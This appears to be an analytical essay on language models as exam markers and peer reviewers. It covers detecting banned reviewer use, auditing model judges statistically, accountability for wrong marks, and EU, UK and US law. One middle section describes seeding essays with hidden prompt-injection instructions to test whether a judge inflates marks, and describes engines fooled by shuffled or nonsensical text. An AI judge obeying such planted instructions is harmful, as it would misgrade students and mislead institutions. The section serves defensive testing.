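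A penalty needs evidence that other people can check and that has no likely innocent explanation. Where using a model is banned, finding two randomly drawn phrases from the paper's hidden text in a review meets that standard, once a person has confirmed that the reviewer wasn't quoting the text. The same match isn't enough where reviewers may upload the paper to a model and use it to polish their prose, because permitted use could produce it. ICML also applied its test to about 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy and rightly took no action over the 2.9% that matched.

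An invented reference can justify a penalty under either kind of rule. Saha and colleagues describe references to papers that don't exist as typical of the evidence conferences act on, and anyone can confirm in a few minutes that a reference is invented. ICML and ICLR hold reviewers responsible for false content however it got there, so the organisers don't have to prove that a model was involved.

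## How to audit a model judge

A hidden marker can show that a reviewer used a model, but not whether the model judged well. An institution that runs its own model can test the model's judgement on any work it chooses. It should do so before relying on the model, throughout its use, and whenever the model, the prompt or the task changes.

New Zealand's exam authority, NZQA, uses software to mark a literacy writing test that students typically take in Year 10. According to its *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, NZQA built the current scoring engine in 2024, tried it on students' work from September 2025, and first used it for live marking in May 2026. Unlike a general model given a prompt, the engine was trained on scripts that people had marked, but an audit of either needs the same steps.

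### Start with the decision and the harm

The auditor first needs to know how the institution will use the model's output. A model could suggest comments on a draft, flag examiners whose marks look odd, or decide alone who passes. Williamson reports a consensus that the evidence must be stronger when the stakes are higher, and stronger still when the machine is the only marker.

The auditor then writes down who would be hurt by a wrong decision and what counts as a serious error. A serious error could be a wrong result on a pass-or-fail test, a mark that is off by ten or more on an essay marked out of 100, or, in a conference review, a false claim that a proof fails. The institution should settle this before anyone sees the audit results, or it will be tempted to set the threshold just above the worst error it finds.

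It also has to specify how the model's marks should relate to examiners' marks. Williamson lists four possible claims from earlier research on essay scoring: that the machine predicts an examiner's mark by whatever method works, that it complements examiners by measuring some qualities better and others worse, that it replicates what examiners do, including their faults, and that it improves on them. If an institution's only evidence is that the marks agree, it can make only the first claim.

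### Why agreement with examiners is not enough

A machine's marks can match examiners' marks because it rewards something that merely tends to accompany good work, such as fluency or length. The match may not last once students know that a machine marks their work and adapt to it. Williamson cites a warning that trial results can therefore mislead if the students didn't know a machine would mark their work.

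The validity framework that Williamson recommends as a reference point asks five questions about an exam:

1. Do the tasks draw out the intended knowledge and skills?
2. Are the marks a dependable measure of them?
3. Do the tasks cover enough of the syllabus?
4. Do the results indicate wider competence?
5. Do they support decisions about further study or work?

A machine marker most directly affects the second question, but it can change the answers to the others. For example, if students start writing for the machine, the same essay question no longer draws out the same skills.

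Subject experts can read answers at every mark level and check that the better ones got more marks. The auditor can also change things that shouldn't matter, such as sentence length, and see whether the mark changes. The gap between human and machine marks should be similar for different groups of students. A language model's explanations of its marks may not reflect how it reached them, according to research cited by Williamson.

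In *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, Dong and Darr (2026) found that the New Zealand engine's total was within one point of the human total on 84.5% of the responses they studied, on a scale from 0 to 16. But the engine seemed to separate content, language and structure less sharply than human markers did, a problem that comparing only total marks would have missed. A student with good ideas and poor organisation could get a fair total and still be misled about what to work on.

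Correlation with human marks can hide large differences in how harshly models mark. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, so the models looked about equally good. But the average marks of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

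Williamson's appendix includes guidelines on automated marking from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers. Under these guidelines, an institution should explain why it uses automated marking, show that the design fits what the exam measures, and use representative, well-marked answers to train any system that needs training. It should evaluate validity, reliability and fairness against clear criteria, and have a process for handling errors. It should also use "bias-free methods", but no human or machine marker can be completely free of bias, so a limit on the size of the bias would be easier to audit.

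### How many scripts to check

The auditor can draw a random sample of scripts and have examiners mark them without seeing the model's marks, to avoid anchoring. Ideally, two examiners agree on each mark. Otherwise, the model's apparent error rate will include the examiners' mistakes.

Suppose the sample has 300 scripts and the model made no serious errors on them. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be:

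(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If an audit of 300 scripts finds no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the serious error rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. When a sample has no serious errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of scripts. One serious error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

At an exam board with seven million scripts, a 1% limit on serious errors allows 70,000 of them. A small sample can also miss a rare fault. The technical fault in Massachusetts affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%. A random sample of 300 would have had a 57% chance of including none of the affected essays, and the state would have needed a sample of about 1,600 for a 95% chance of including at least one.

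Estimating how common errors are takes a different calculation. If the auditor expects an error rate *p* of about 10% and wants to know it to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of scripts needed is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.03² = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009 ≈ 384

Halving the margin of error to 1.5 points would take four times as many scripts. Cohort size hardly matters unless the cohort is small, so a national exam needs little more checking than a large university course.

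Checking fairness takes many more scripts. If 5% of students belong to a particular group, a random sample of 384 will include about 19 of them, and the margin of error on the model's error rate for that group will be roughly 13 points either way. Even if the model were wrong twice as often for that group, the sample might well not show it, so the auditor should sample each important group separately.

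These formulas work only for random samples. Dong and Darr had 32,406 responses from the first live round, all marked blind by people, but NZQA had chosen responses near the expected pass marks, responses the engine scored with low confidence, and a sample of those with scores of 1 or 4. This was a sensible use of markers' time, since a second reading is most likely to help with those responses, but it doesn't give an error rate for the whole cohort, as Dong and Darr warn. The engine may do better on easier responses, but people were less likely to read a response it had confidently placed far from the pass mark. Dong and Darr suggest adding a random or stratified sample, and even a few hundred responses would help.

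### Planting what a random sample misses

If 1% of works contain manipulation, a random sample of 300 will contain about three manipulated works, and one sample in 20 will contain none. Even if the model resisted all three attempts, manipulation could still work up to 63% of the time, by the same reasoning as before. To find 300 manipulated works by random sampling, an auditor would have to go through about 30,000 works. Before launch there may be none to find, because nobody yet has a reason to manipulate the model.

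A seeded test gives the judge works with known flaws or known manipulation. For example, the auditor can take 300 ordinary essays, add the same hidden instruction to each, and compare the marks with and without it. If no mark rises, the 95% upper limit on that trick's success rate is about 1%. This comparison doesn't need an examiner, because the hidden instruction shouldn't change the mark. But the judge has to mark the original essays several times, so that the auditor doesn't mistake ordinary variation between runs for a successful attack.

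A good seeded test also controls for the side effects of an edit. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) tested whether models penalise authors for admitting limitations. Guo deleted those admissions from 21 papers and, for comparison, the same amount of background text from other copies. Without the comparison, a change in score might have come from making the paper shorter. The scores hardly differed, so those models seem to penalise authors little for admitting limitations.

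An auditor who plants errors also needs a reliable answer key. Alharbi left evidence elsewhere in each paper that contradicted the planted error, so a careful reader had a fair chance of finding it. A model then decided whether each review had identified the error's location and nature. Alharbi checked 63 of these decisions by hand and agreed with 92.1% of them. That leaves too much doubt when the reviewing models found only 12.1% of the errors, so an institution should have people check more of these decisions.

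NZQA has been too quick to rule out manipulation. In reply to an information request, it said that prompt injection (planted instructions) does not affect its engine because the engine was trained on human scoring. Such training may well make the engine less likely to obey commands, but Williamson cites research in which engines built on the language model BERT gave undeservedly high marks to essays with shuffled words and to nonsense in complex language. A seeded test with a few hundred altered scripts would provide much better evidence than reasoning from how the engine was trained.

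The people who built a system will mostly test the tricks they already know, and a defence that stops those can still miss nearly all others. Institutions therefore need outside testers who can use the real system, try any tricks they like and report which ones work. Teachers, students and experienced reviewers may be as useful as security specialists, because they know what people are likely to try.

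The final test set should stay confidential. Developers who can see it can tune a model to pass, and the model may already have been trained on the works in it. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers that ICLR 2026 had already decided on. It recognised 28, and all 27 first authors it named were correct. An older version, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted all 11 decided papers that it reported recognising, though its usual acceptance rates would have led it to accept about five. A conference that tested a model on last year's papers could be measuring what the model remembers instead of how well it reviews.

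Keeping the test set secret makes it harder for the public to check the audit. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the types of flaw and the results, and to let an independent auditor see the test items. The institution can release old items once it has replaced them. It also needs the model's provider to agree not to keep the test set or train on it, since running the test may mean sending the provider every item.

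### Correcting a cohort's average

A double-marked random sample can also correct the model's average. The method, called prediction-powered inference, starts with the model's average over all the scripts and adds the average difference between human and model marks in the sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for yes-or-no judgements, and the same idea works for marks:

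corrected average = model's average + average of (human mark − model mark)

Suppose a model gives 10,000 scripts an average mark of 62. Examiners mark a random 400 of them and, on average, give 2.5 marks less than the model gave them. The corrected average is 62 − 2.5 = 59.5.

If the differences between human and model marks have a standard deviation of 8, the margin of error is about 1.96 × 8 / √400, or 0.8 marks. Using only the 400 human marks, which have a standard deviation of 12, would give a margin of about 1.2. The model's marks therefore reduce the margin of error even though they are biased.

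The correction fails if the 400 scripts don't represent the rest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the sample and the live work can introduce a bias that the paper's diagnostic checks wouldn't detect, and that small samples can make the corrected estimates unstable. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) doesn't report results with fewer than 15 human-labelled items, but 15 is far too few for most exams.

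The correction also doesn't fix individual marks. If the model gives one student 12 marks too many and another 7 too few, the average difference between human and model marks is (−12 + 7) / 2 = −2.5. Taking 2.5 marks off both students leaves the first 9.5 marks too high and the second 9.5 too low. This corrects the average, but the student who was marked too harshly is now worse off.

Sunkavalli found the same difficulty with real essays. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, one harsh model failed 56% of all the essays even though their human marks were passes. Using 100 human-marked essays to correct the model's average cut these wrongful fails to 10%, but the model then wrongly passed 16%, so 26% of essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark. The human marks came from essay-correction websites and contain errors, so some of these disagreements may not be model errors. Still,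 an exam board could use the corrected average to compare year groups, but shouldn't use the corrected marks to decide who passes.

### Checking during use and after every change

During live marking, people should keep reading a small random sample blind. Technical faults often affect works processed together, so the sample should include some works from every batch. The auditor should also examine each response where the human and machine marks are far apart. The New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER, 2026) identified six such outliers in its first review of the New Zealand engine. NZQA investigated them and added safeguards so that it could consider similar responses for human marking.

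Another check is to give the model the same few works at regular intervals, because a provider can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Sunkavalli used 12 fixed essays, called canaries, and planned to halt the study and void the data if a model's marks on them shifted. During the study, one provider withdrew a model altogether, and the next canary check revealed it.

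The number of fixed works an audit needs depends on the smallest change that matters. In Sunkavalli's tests, re-marking 20 essays was enough to detect four of five version changes reliably. The fifth change moved the average score by only 19 points out of 1,000, and detecting it took about 100 essays.

Updating a model can change its marks a lot. In Sunkavalli's study, the average mark fell by 133 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced version 4.5, while an update to an Amazon model raised the average by 125. A school that switched to the newer Sonnet between two year groups could mistake the drop for a large decline in its students' writing.

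More recent models have the same problem. Guo had two versions of Claude Opus review 183 random submissions to ICLR 2027. Version 4.6 scored 62% of them on the accepting side of the scale, while version 5.5 scored only 10% that high. The gap between two Google models was slightly larger. About 24% of the initial human reviews at the conference were on the accepting side, so by that standard the older Opus was far too generous and the newer one too harsh. Telling both Opus versions that about 30% of papers are accepted didn't close the gap between them.

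The Opus versions agreed better on which papers were stronger, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of 57 papers. A conference could therefore use each version's ranking instead of its raw scores, though the choice of version would still determine whether some papers were selected. When Guo had each version select its top 17 papers, only about 12 were the same on average.

Checking only the average score can miss changes in which items a model ranks highest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) report that an update to a Mistral model replaced 59% of the research proposals in its top 30%. The model gave 93% of proposals the same score, so much of the selection must have depended on how the researchers broke ties. An audit should have caught that problem before the update, because a model that can't distinguish between most proposals shouldn't be used to select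 them.

A model judge also needs retesting when its prompt or task changes. Sunkavalli found that rewording an English marking guide substantially changed which models were harshest, though rewording a Portuguese one had much less effect. The need to retest is a particular problem for exam boards in England, which set new questions every year. Williamson cites advice to check a marking system's performance on each new exam, which means having people mark some of the answers first. This reduces the savings, but without it a board might not discover that the system handled a question badly until after results day.

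Retraining produces a new model too, even if the institution keeps the old name. NZQA's engine exactly matched human marks for individual criteria 72.7% of the time in the 2025 trial and 79.6% in the first live round, after retraining. Dong and Darr think retraining may have helped, but the questions, students and selection of scripts also differed. Running the old and new versions on the same confidential scripts would have shown whether it did.

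### What to record and when to stop

An institution can investigate a bad judgement only if it kept enough information to reconstruct it.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and surrounding software | Which other works the same system judged |
| Full prompt and mark scheme | Whether a change of wording affected the marks |
| The work exactly as the model received it | Whether conversion lost or altered any text |
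| The model's raw output | Whether the software recorded the mark correctly |
| Every human change, with the reason and whether the person had seen the model's mark | Whether human checks catch errors |

The surrounding software can affect a model's judgments. When Guo replaced the standard instructions in the program used to run Claude, the share of papers that Opus 4.6 would accept fell from 82% to 57%, while every score from Opus 5.5 stayed the same. The raw output also matters because software may change a mark before saving it. In Sunkavalli's study, some models returned marks that the scale didn't allow, and the software changed them to the nearest permitted mark but kept the originals.

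The institution should also decide before launch which results will make it stop using the model:

- The random sample no longer supports the agreed limit on serious errors.
- The gap between human and model marks is too large for any group of students.
- A planted manipulation works more often than the agreed limit, or an outside tester finds a new one that does.
- The model's marks on the fixed works shift by more than its normal variation.
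- Nobody can establish which version judged a work.

Stopping at the first serious error would be too strict in most cases. If the true rate of serious errors were 0.2%, a sample of 300 scripts would still have a 45% chance of containing at least one. A better rule would be to hold back the results after one error, look for a cause, and check about 175 more scripts. If those contain no serious errors, the upper limit on the error rate returns to about 1%, though allowing a second check reduces the confidence from 95% to about 92%. If they contain another serious error, people should take over the marking.

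The institution must therefore be able to re-mark every script by hand if the larger sample goes badly. For the May 2025 test, NZQA hired 43 experienced markers to double-mark selected scripts. An exam board that had let its examiners go couldn't follow its stopping rule, because it would lack the markers to re-mark the scripts.

### Who ran the audits of 2025 and 2026

NZQA commissioned two outside organisations to audit its engine. NZCER examined the marks, and the technology company ClearPoint examined the software. Each reported once before the first live round and once after it, and NZQA published all four reports. NZQA accepted all the recommendations in ClearPoint's first report, *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026). After the live round, ClearPoint (2026) checked whether NZQA had acted on them. According to the findings that NZQA quotes, it largely had.

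An audit isn't fully independent when the exam authority chooses the auditors and sets their questions. But the reports include criticisms and name the people or firm responsible, which is more than most institutions offer. NZQA's web page links to the full report but gives the high agreement figures without the warning that they came from selected scripts. Dong and Darr also relied on comparisons with human marks and did not plant manipulated scripts.

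After a Massachusetts teacher reported wrong essay scores in mid-July 2025, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated. It rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The company responsible for the scoring therefore also checked how far the fault had spread.

The model calls for an audit can be cheap. Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, spent about $460 on more than 110,000 calls and released the scores and code. The essays in that audit already had human marks, though, and paying examiners to mark new ones would have cost much more. Guo, also an independent researcher, registered predictions about ICLR 2027 before the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026. Institutions could similarly publish their error limits and stopping rules before marking starts.

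## Who answers for a wrong judgement

An audit can measure how often an institution's model is wrong, but a student with a wrong mark needs someone to correct it. Suppose a university has a model mark a final-year exam. The model gives 52 to a script that deserves 64, the lecturer approves the mark, and the student narrowly misses an upper second. Suppose also that a conference reviewer asks a chatbot to look for flaws in a paper. The chatbot wrongly flags a step in the main proof as invalid, the reviewer repeats the claim, and the area chair recommends rejection because of it.

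### Three separate duties

The lecturer and the reviewer answer for what they signed. The lecturer should have read the script, and the reviewer should have worked through the disputed step before telling the authors it was wrong. Neither can blame the model, because checking its output was their job.

People can only answer for what they had the time and authority to do. A lecturer with 200 scripts to approve in a four-hour afternoon has 72 seconds for each. A signature given after so short a check identifies who will be blamed for an error, but it is very weak evidence that the mark is right.

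The university therefore has its own duty, even when a lecturer has signed off the marks. It chose the model, wrote the instructions and decided how long the lecturer would have. It is also the only party that can see all the marks together. If the model takes 12 marks off everyone who answered in an unusual order, each lecturer might see only one or two odd results and dismiss them.

The conference didn't choose the chatbot and may have banned it, but it still answers for how many papers it assigned the reviewer and for an area chair who acted on a serious claim that nobody had checked. If the authors explained in their rebuttal why the step holds, the conference also answers for whether anyone read the explanation.

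The supplier has a duty to provide a tool that works as claimed, and to tell the buyer what it was tested on, where it fails and when it changes. If the marking software dropped the last page of the script, the supplier should answer for that, but it shouldn't have to answer for a university's decision to mark philosophy essays with a tool tested on short science answers. The supplier may have almost no responsibility in the conference case, because it sold a general chatbot to a private customer and has no contract with the conference.

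When institutions leave these duties vague, individuals tend to bear the burden. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude from interviews with conference organisers that unclear policies leave individual scholars to interpret and enforce the rules, and that junior authors and reviewers suffer most. Giving reviewers fewer papers would do more for authors than telling reviewers they are "fully responsible", but it is much harder for a conference to do.

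### Punishing reviewers through their papers

ICML enforced the reviewer's duty severely in 2026. It rejected 497 papers because their reciprocal reviewers, identified with hidden markers, had broken its ban on using language models. If those papers were typical of the conference, about 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted.

There is a good case for the penalty. ICML points out that these reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule, and that it did not impose the ban on anyone who had strongly preferred the permissive policy. Each rejected paper's designated reciprocal reviewer had broken the rule, so on this view the paper's authors owed the conference honest reviewing and didn't provide it. Since reviewers are unpaid, a conference can threaten them with little else besides rejecting their own papers.

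The first argument against rejecting papers for a reviewer's offence is that it also punishes the reviewer's co-authors. ICML had about three distinct authors for every submission, so if the rejected papers were typical, at least 1,000 places on their author lists belonged to people other than the offending reviewer. A doctoral student can hardly supervise how a professor writes reviews, and may need the paper more than the professor does.

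The penalty was also uneven. ICML could reject a paper for a breach only if the paper's designated reciprocal reviewer had broken the ban, and one flagged review by that person was enough. Anyone else who broke the ban would have faced a much lighter penalty. ICML said it was not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, so someone who read a paper carefully and had a model write up their assessment could have received the same penalty as someone who never opened the paper.

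The punishment also hurt authors who had done nothing wrong but whose papers the punished reviewers were reviewing. Deleting the reviews meant that area chairs might have to find replacements late in the process, and ICML warned that some of the punished reviewers might stop responding.

ICML was fairly restrained in rejecting only the papers that the offender was designated to review for. Its general rules allow it to reject every submission by any reviewer, reciprocal or not, who neglects their duties, "regardless of the merit of the submission". Neglect includes missing deadlines and writing poor reviews.

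Venues could instead ban offenders from reviewing. This would protect future authors, but it is a weak punishment because it spares offenders work. A one-year ban on submitting papers would hurt offenders more, and co-authors on new projects could plan around it. But it would also hurt anyone already working on a project with an offender, since they can't honestly drop a real contributor from the author list. Taking away reviewing awards or public credit would affect only the offender, but it won't deter people who don't care about credit.

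A conference could instead punish bad reviews however they were written. It would then penalise a reviewer who wrote three dismissive lines without a model, but not one who used a model to polish an excellent review. This fits the harm to authors much better. However, someone would have to judge thousands of reviews, and the ICML trial suggested that area chairs give some credit for length alone. This policy also wouldn't address the wrong done to authors who asked for and were promised reviewers without models but didn't get them, even if the review was good.

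Conferences probably need both kinds of rule, with a more carefully targeted penalty. ICML could have given the offending reviewer's co-authors a week to complete the missing reviews, and rejected their paper only if none of them did. It could then have barred the offender from submitting the following year. Authors would still have a strong reason to choose their reciprocal reviewer carefully, and a student co-author would have some way to save the paper.

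### What "academic judgement" protects

A student given a mark of 52 can appeal to the university. If that fails, students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA), which reviews how universities treat their students. But section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 excludes a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment", so the OIA can't decide that the script deserved 64.

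In the October 2026 Wonkhe piece, Jim Dickinson argues that marking with models could weaken this protection. Universities can refuse to debate a mark because an expert looked at the work and formed a view. A student can't dispute that view but can dispute whether anyone formed one. Who or what decided the mark is a question of fact, which the OIA can look into.

Much of this fits the guidance in the OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)*. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and adds that not every judgement an academic makes will qualify. Marks and degree classes normally qualify, but the fairness of the procedure, the facts of the complaint and evidence of bias don't. Dickinson's claim that the OIA may ask whether an expert formed a view is a natural inference, but the guidance never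 states it.

The closest legal test is the High Court case *Mustafa v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education* (2013). Hazim Mustafa, a master's student at Queen Mary, University of London, got no marks for an essay because the university found he had plagiarised parts of it. It had told him that 32% of the essay matched a single website. The adjudicator treated the finding of plagiarism as academic judgement and declined to review it, so Mustafa went to court.

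Mr Justice Males held that a finding of plagiarism often, but not always, needs academic judgement. No judgement is needed if a student copies a whole article from the internet and software shows a 100% match. Males also wrote that, whatever makes a judgement academic, "there must still be an exercise of judgment". This supports Dickinson, because nobody exercises judgement when a mark passes straight from a model to a transcript.

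Mustafa lost, though, for a reason that helps universities. He had put reference numbers at the ends of paragraphs, and academics had to decide whether that properly acknowledged text he had copied word for word. The university used software to find matching text, but a person who knew the subject always made the decision. Using a machine for part of the work evidently doesn't remove the protection.

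A university could also argue, more boldly, that what an essay is worth remains a matter of academic judgement even if a model decided it. Section 12 of the Act excludes complaints about *matters* of academic judgement without mentioning who or what did the judging, and Males called the choice of mark a "paradigm case" of such judgement. I doubt this argument would succeed, because it would give a university complete protection for a mark that no academic had considered.

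Even if the student wins that argument, the OIA won't award the 64. At most, it could sensibly find that the university failed to mark the work properly and recommend that an academic mark it. The protection would be weaker, but a university that had kept its markers could accept the result.

The harder case is a lecturer who looked at the script for 72 seconds and clicked "approve". The lecturer will probably say, perhaps sincerely, that they read it and agreed with the mark, and the student has almost no way to show otherwise.

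A complaint that the OIA decided in July 2025 shows how difficult this is. *AI and academic misconduct* (OIA, 2025) describes an MBA student who thought the feedback on their dissertation was too generic to be useful. An AI detector had also classed part of the feedback as AI-generated. The student wanted the work reconsidered and more detailed feedback. The university replied that the marker hadn't used AI and that its markers followed a set template for consistency.

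The OIA rejected the complaint. It thought the university was reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to the result of an unreliable detector, and it treated the criticism of the feedback's quality as a challenge to academic judgement. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

That seems right on the evidence, since the marker denied using AI and the OIA had no good reason to disbelieve them. But the case doesn't settle what happens when a university openly uses a model. If the university's procedure has a model propose the mark, the marker has to explain what they added to it. The second marker and the external examiner would help only if they hadn't relied on the same proposal.

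There may be few other cases to learn from. The OIA reports in *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* that nearly all the complaints it receives about AI come from students accused of misusing it, and that the number is still low.

When the OIA rejects a student's complaint as a matter of academic judgement, the student has 14 days to ask for a different reviewer to look at that decision, according to Wonkhe's *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA’s drive for simplicity*. The student would use this request to argue that the dispute is about how the university reached the mark. The OIA is replacing its rules and intends the new ones to apply from autumn 2027. Dickinson reports that the draft describes academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the right expertise can make. If that wording survives, it will be slightly harder to argue that a model's mark counts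 as academic judgement.

### The EU's rules for marking systems

The EU's AI Act puts duties on suppliers and institutions before anything goes wrong. It classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must test them, document them, build in logging and design them so that people can oversee them. Institutions must assign competent people to oversee the systems, keep the logs for at least six months and tell the people affected that such a system is in use.

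None of this binds anyone yet. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act, these rules will apply to education from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards. A supplier that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the corresponding rules, but only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October.

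A system already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If it is intended for public authorities, its supplier and users must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private university could therefore keep using an old marking system for years without meeting the new requirements.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a marking system as high-risk if it helps to determine a final grade, or an intermediate grade that counts towards one, even if it only proposes the grade. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. A university therefore can't avoid the rules by having a lecturer sign off each mark.

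Feedback that only helps students learn is not high-risk, but the classification depends on how teachers use the output. One of the Commission's examples is a learning assistant that reports on each student's progress at the end of a unit. It counts as high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports to decide grades. A tool that a school already has could therefore become high-risk if a teacher starts using its reports for grading.

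The Act also covers a university that builds its own marking system out of an ordinary chatbot. Under Article 25, anyone who turns a general system to a high-risk purpose takes on the supplier's legal duties. The original supplier must then give them the information and technical access they need, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses. The 2026 amendments added fines for suppliers that fail to cooperate. A university should read the chatbot's terms before it starts, because if they exclude high-risk uses, it could have to meet all of the supplier's duties without the supplier's help.

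Some disputes will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national regulator. Under the amendments, the Office supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It can order the developer to explain the system, give access to it and preserve data. An individual student could not obtain any of this from a model developer.

### Decisions that nobody made

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A failed degree would very likely count as such an effect. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. The European Commission's draft guidelines warn that marking systems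 "may lead to automated decision-making" within the meaning of Article 22.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if a human approves it only quickly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency that sold scores to lenders was itself making automated decisions if the lenders drew strongly on those scores in deciding whether to lend. A student could argue that a model's marks are also automated decisions when lecturers approve nearly all of them, but the argument might fail because marking is a different setting.

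The UK rewrote its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Institutions have more freedom to make such decisions than under the EU's rule, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell the person about the decision, and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest it. The student with the 72-second lecturer would raise much the same question under this law as in a complaint to the OIA, and a university that can't show meaningful involvement could lose both cases.

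In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), a student sued a public university that had dismissed him after he failed an important medical exam. The US Supreme Court sided with the university. It held that judges may override an academic decision only if the decision departs so far from accepted norms that the people responsible evidently didn't exercise professional judgement. That standard is very hard to meet, and the case didn't involve computers, but a student whose exam nobody read would have a better argument under it than Ewing did.

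Peer review escapes nearly all of these rules.

| Law | Marks that count towards a degree | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Covered, even if a person approves the mark | Not covered as education |
| EU data protection law | Covered if no person really decides | Perhaps, if a model rejects a paper alone |
| UK data protection law | Covered if no person is meaningfully involved | Perhaps, if a model rejects a paper alone |
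| Higher Education Act 2004 (England and Wales) | The OIA can review the process but not the academic judgement | Not covered |
| *Ewing* (US public universities) | Courts intervene only if nobody exercised professional judgement | Not covered |

The education category in the AI Act covers only systems used in or for educational institutions, and the Commission describes the people it protects as learners, such as students and apprentices. It doesn't cover researchers submitting to a conference. A model that a university uses to grade a doctoral thesis is therefore high-risk, but the same model isn't when a conference uses it to review a chapter of that thesis as a paper, even though a rejection might harm the student's career more than a bad grade would. A university's use of a model to assess researchers' papers for hiring or promotion could fall under the Act's separate category for employment.

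The data protection rules could apply, since organisers know who wrote each paper even when reviewers don't. But they apply only when no person really decides. At AAAI and the La Caixa foundation, people still make the decision to reject. A conference that let a model desk-reject papers on its own would be taking a legal risk.

### What a real appeal needs

To appeal properly, a student needs to know that a model helped set the mark. The MBA student had to rely on a detector, which the OIA reasonably distrusted. A university that uses a model openly can tell all students before the exam and explain on the results page what the model did.

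The student also needs reasons from the person who made the decision, because a model can produce a fluent explanation for a mark of 52 that has little to do with how it arrived at that mark. The lecturer should be able to point to what the answer lacked. If they can't, they may have accepted the model's mark without assessing the answer themselves.

A student who appeals needs the record of which version of the model marked the script, what instructions it had, what mark it proposed and whether the lecturer saw that mark before deciding their own. Only the university holds this record, so it should bear the burden of proof. If it can't show that an academic formed a view, the appeal should proceed as though none did. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is probably too short here, since a complaint may spend several months in the university's own procedures.

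Above all, the student needs someone new to mark the script without seeing the 52. A second academic who is asked whether 52 was reasonable may start from that mark, and the anchoring experiments suggest that many would stay close to it. Marking the script afresh is a change from A-level practice, where a reviewer corrects errors in the existing mark instead of marking the script again. That practice makes sense if an examiner has already read the answer carefully, but much less if the first proper reading happens on appeal.

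Marking scripts afresh on appeal need not take much staff time. Suppose a model marks 10,000 students' exam scripts, 3% of the students appeal, and a person takes 20 minutes to mark a script. The appeals would take 100 hours, compared with more than 3,300 to mark every script by hand. If so many students appealed that the university no longer saved time, it would have good reason to question the model's marking.

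When an appeal succeeds, the university should also find and re-mark every other script with the same fault, whether or not the student appealed. A lecturer's slip may affect one script, but a model that undermarked a script because of the order in which the student answered has probably done the same to others, and most of those students won't have appealed. In Massachusetts, one teacher's complaint led to the discovery of about 1,400 wrongly scored essays.

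Conference authors can rarely appeal a decision on the merits. They can reply to reviews before the decision, but once it is final they usually have to submit elsewhere. Chakravorti and colleagues describe authors as having "little recourse", and cite earlier research in which resubmitted papers were more likely to be rejected.

Giving every rejected author a fresh review isn't realistic. ICML rejected about 18,000 papers in 2026, and if a fifth of their authors appealed, it would have to find reviewers for another 3,600. But a conference could hear appeals limited to factual claims that someone can check. In the proof example, the authors would identify the sentence in the review and the step of the proof it gets wrong. A person who hadn't seen the scores or the rest of the reviews would then decide whether the step holds. If it does, the area chair would have to reconsider the paper without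 that criticism.

Such an appeal would not help authors who think a reviewer undervalued their idea. But it would suit the mistakes that models make, since a common one is criticising a paper for lacking something it plainly contains. The best time to hear it is during the rebuttal period, when the authors already have the reviews and the conference hasn't yet filled its programme.

Reviewers accused of breaking the rules on models have also been judged by an institution, and some could lose a paper. They should be told what evidence the conference has and given a chance to answer it, and someone who wasn't involved in the accusation should review the case before the penalty takes effect.
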